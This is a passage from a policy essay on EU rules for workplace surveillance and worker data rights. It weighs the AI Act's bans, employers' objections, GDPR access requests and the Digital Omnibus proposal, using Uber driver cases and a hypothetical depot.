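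A ban also stops people who would benefit from the banned practice. A packer alone in a cold store might want an alarm that detects panic in his voice, which is why the AI Act exempts medical and safety uses. Bans therefore suit practices that are harmful almost everywhere. Measuring how fast people work isn't one of them, since employers can use the same data to set a reasonable target or a brutal one.

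### The employers' case against more rules

Employers' organisations object to adding any of these kinds of rules. In *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*, Lilliehöök writes for the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise that the planned Quality Jobs Act should focus on simplification, competitiveness and respect for national labour market models. In Sweden, unions and employers settle much of working life by collective agreement, and a detailed EU law could take decisions away from the people who know the workplace. This is a good argument for letting strong agreements replace detailed rules, but it does not help workers who have no union to make an agreement.

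Critics can also argue that Europe already has plenty of law and that it works. In an OECD survey of employers, 90% of US managers say their firms use at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Citing the same research, Stan (2026) reports in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* that 67% of US firms use software to sanction workers but only 4% of European firms do, and attributes this much larger gap to the law.

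Law is a plausible explanation, since dismissing someone is much easier in the US. But the survey relies on managers' answers, and European managers have more reason to keep quiet about automated sanctions. If Stan is right, the figures are at least as good a reason to keep the existing protections as to add no new ones. Most of the tools are not AI, so the AI Act will not cover them if those protections weaken.

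### Who gets to see the data

Every safeguard described so far depends on information that the employer holds. Article 15 of the GDPR lets workers request a copy of their own data. *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, published by the German political foundation FES, draws on experts in ten EU countries and concludes that workplace data rights are widely underenforced. FES found the right of access to be one of the few that work well in practice, and workers have used it to gather evidence for labour disputes. FES reports that the first platform worker whom an Italian court recognised as an employee obtained some of his evidence this way.

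The Digital Omnibus, the Commission's proposal to amend the GDPR, would make such requests easier to refuse. An employer could reject a request, or charge for it, if it considered that the worker was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. To examine the effect, a study for the European Trade Union Institute by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim, including those against Uber and Ola (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*).

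In one case, six Uber drivers asked for their data to learn how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them. Under the proposal, Uber could have replied that they were collecting evidence for an employment dispute. The drivers might then have needed narrower requests or a lawyer to see records Uber already held. In another case, an Amsterdam court sided with three of four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed, partly because nobody had heard their side. Ponce Del Castillo and Le Bonniec argue that the looser test of necessity would have strengthened Uber's position there too.

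An exercise like this is useful because the Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment. But it only predicts how judges would read new wording, and it comes from an institute that has a side in the debate. Workers or regulators had won all four cases, so the exercise could show only what workers might lose, not how many pointless or malicious requests the reform would spare employers.

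The German employers' confederation BDA's *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026) argues that clearer limits on access requests would prevent abuse and relieve smaller firms while still protecting employees' rights. According to Turki, the Commission expects its package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers far more than access requests. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* reports that the Commission also insists personal data and fundamental rights will remain protected.

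Some requests surely are abusive, for instance when a dismissed manager demands every email that mentions him in order to extract a larger settlement. The EU's data protection regulators welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted it to depend on abusive intention, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of their joint opinion. That definition could stop requests like the manager's without stopping those from the Uber drivers.

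That distinction would determine whether the depot's packers could check for retaliation without a works council. Each packer can request only his own data, so 60 who chose the card over the fingerprint clock and 60 who didn't would each have to request their own rotas and let a union compare them. According to Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus: Deregulation Dressed as Innovation*, the Commission's version would give employers more room to decline such union-supported requests. The depot could truthfully object that the packers were preparing a dispute. Under the regulators' version, it would have to show that they meant to abuse their right to request data, which would be hard because they want to know why they work so many Saturdays.
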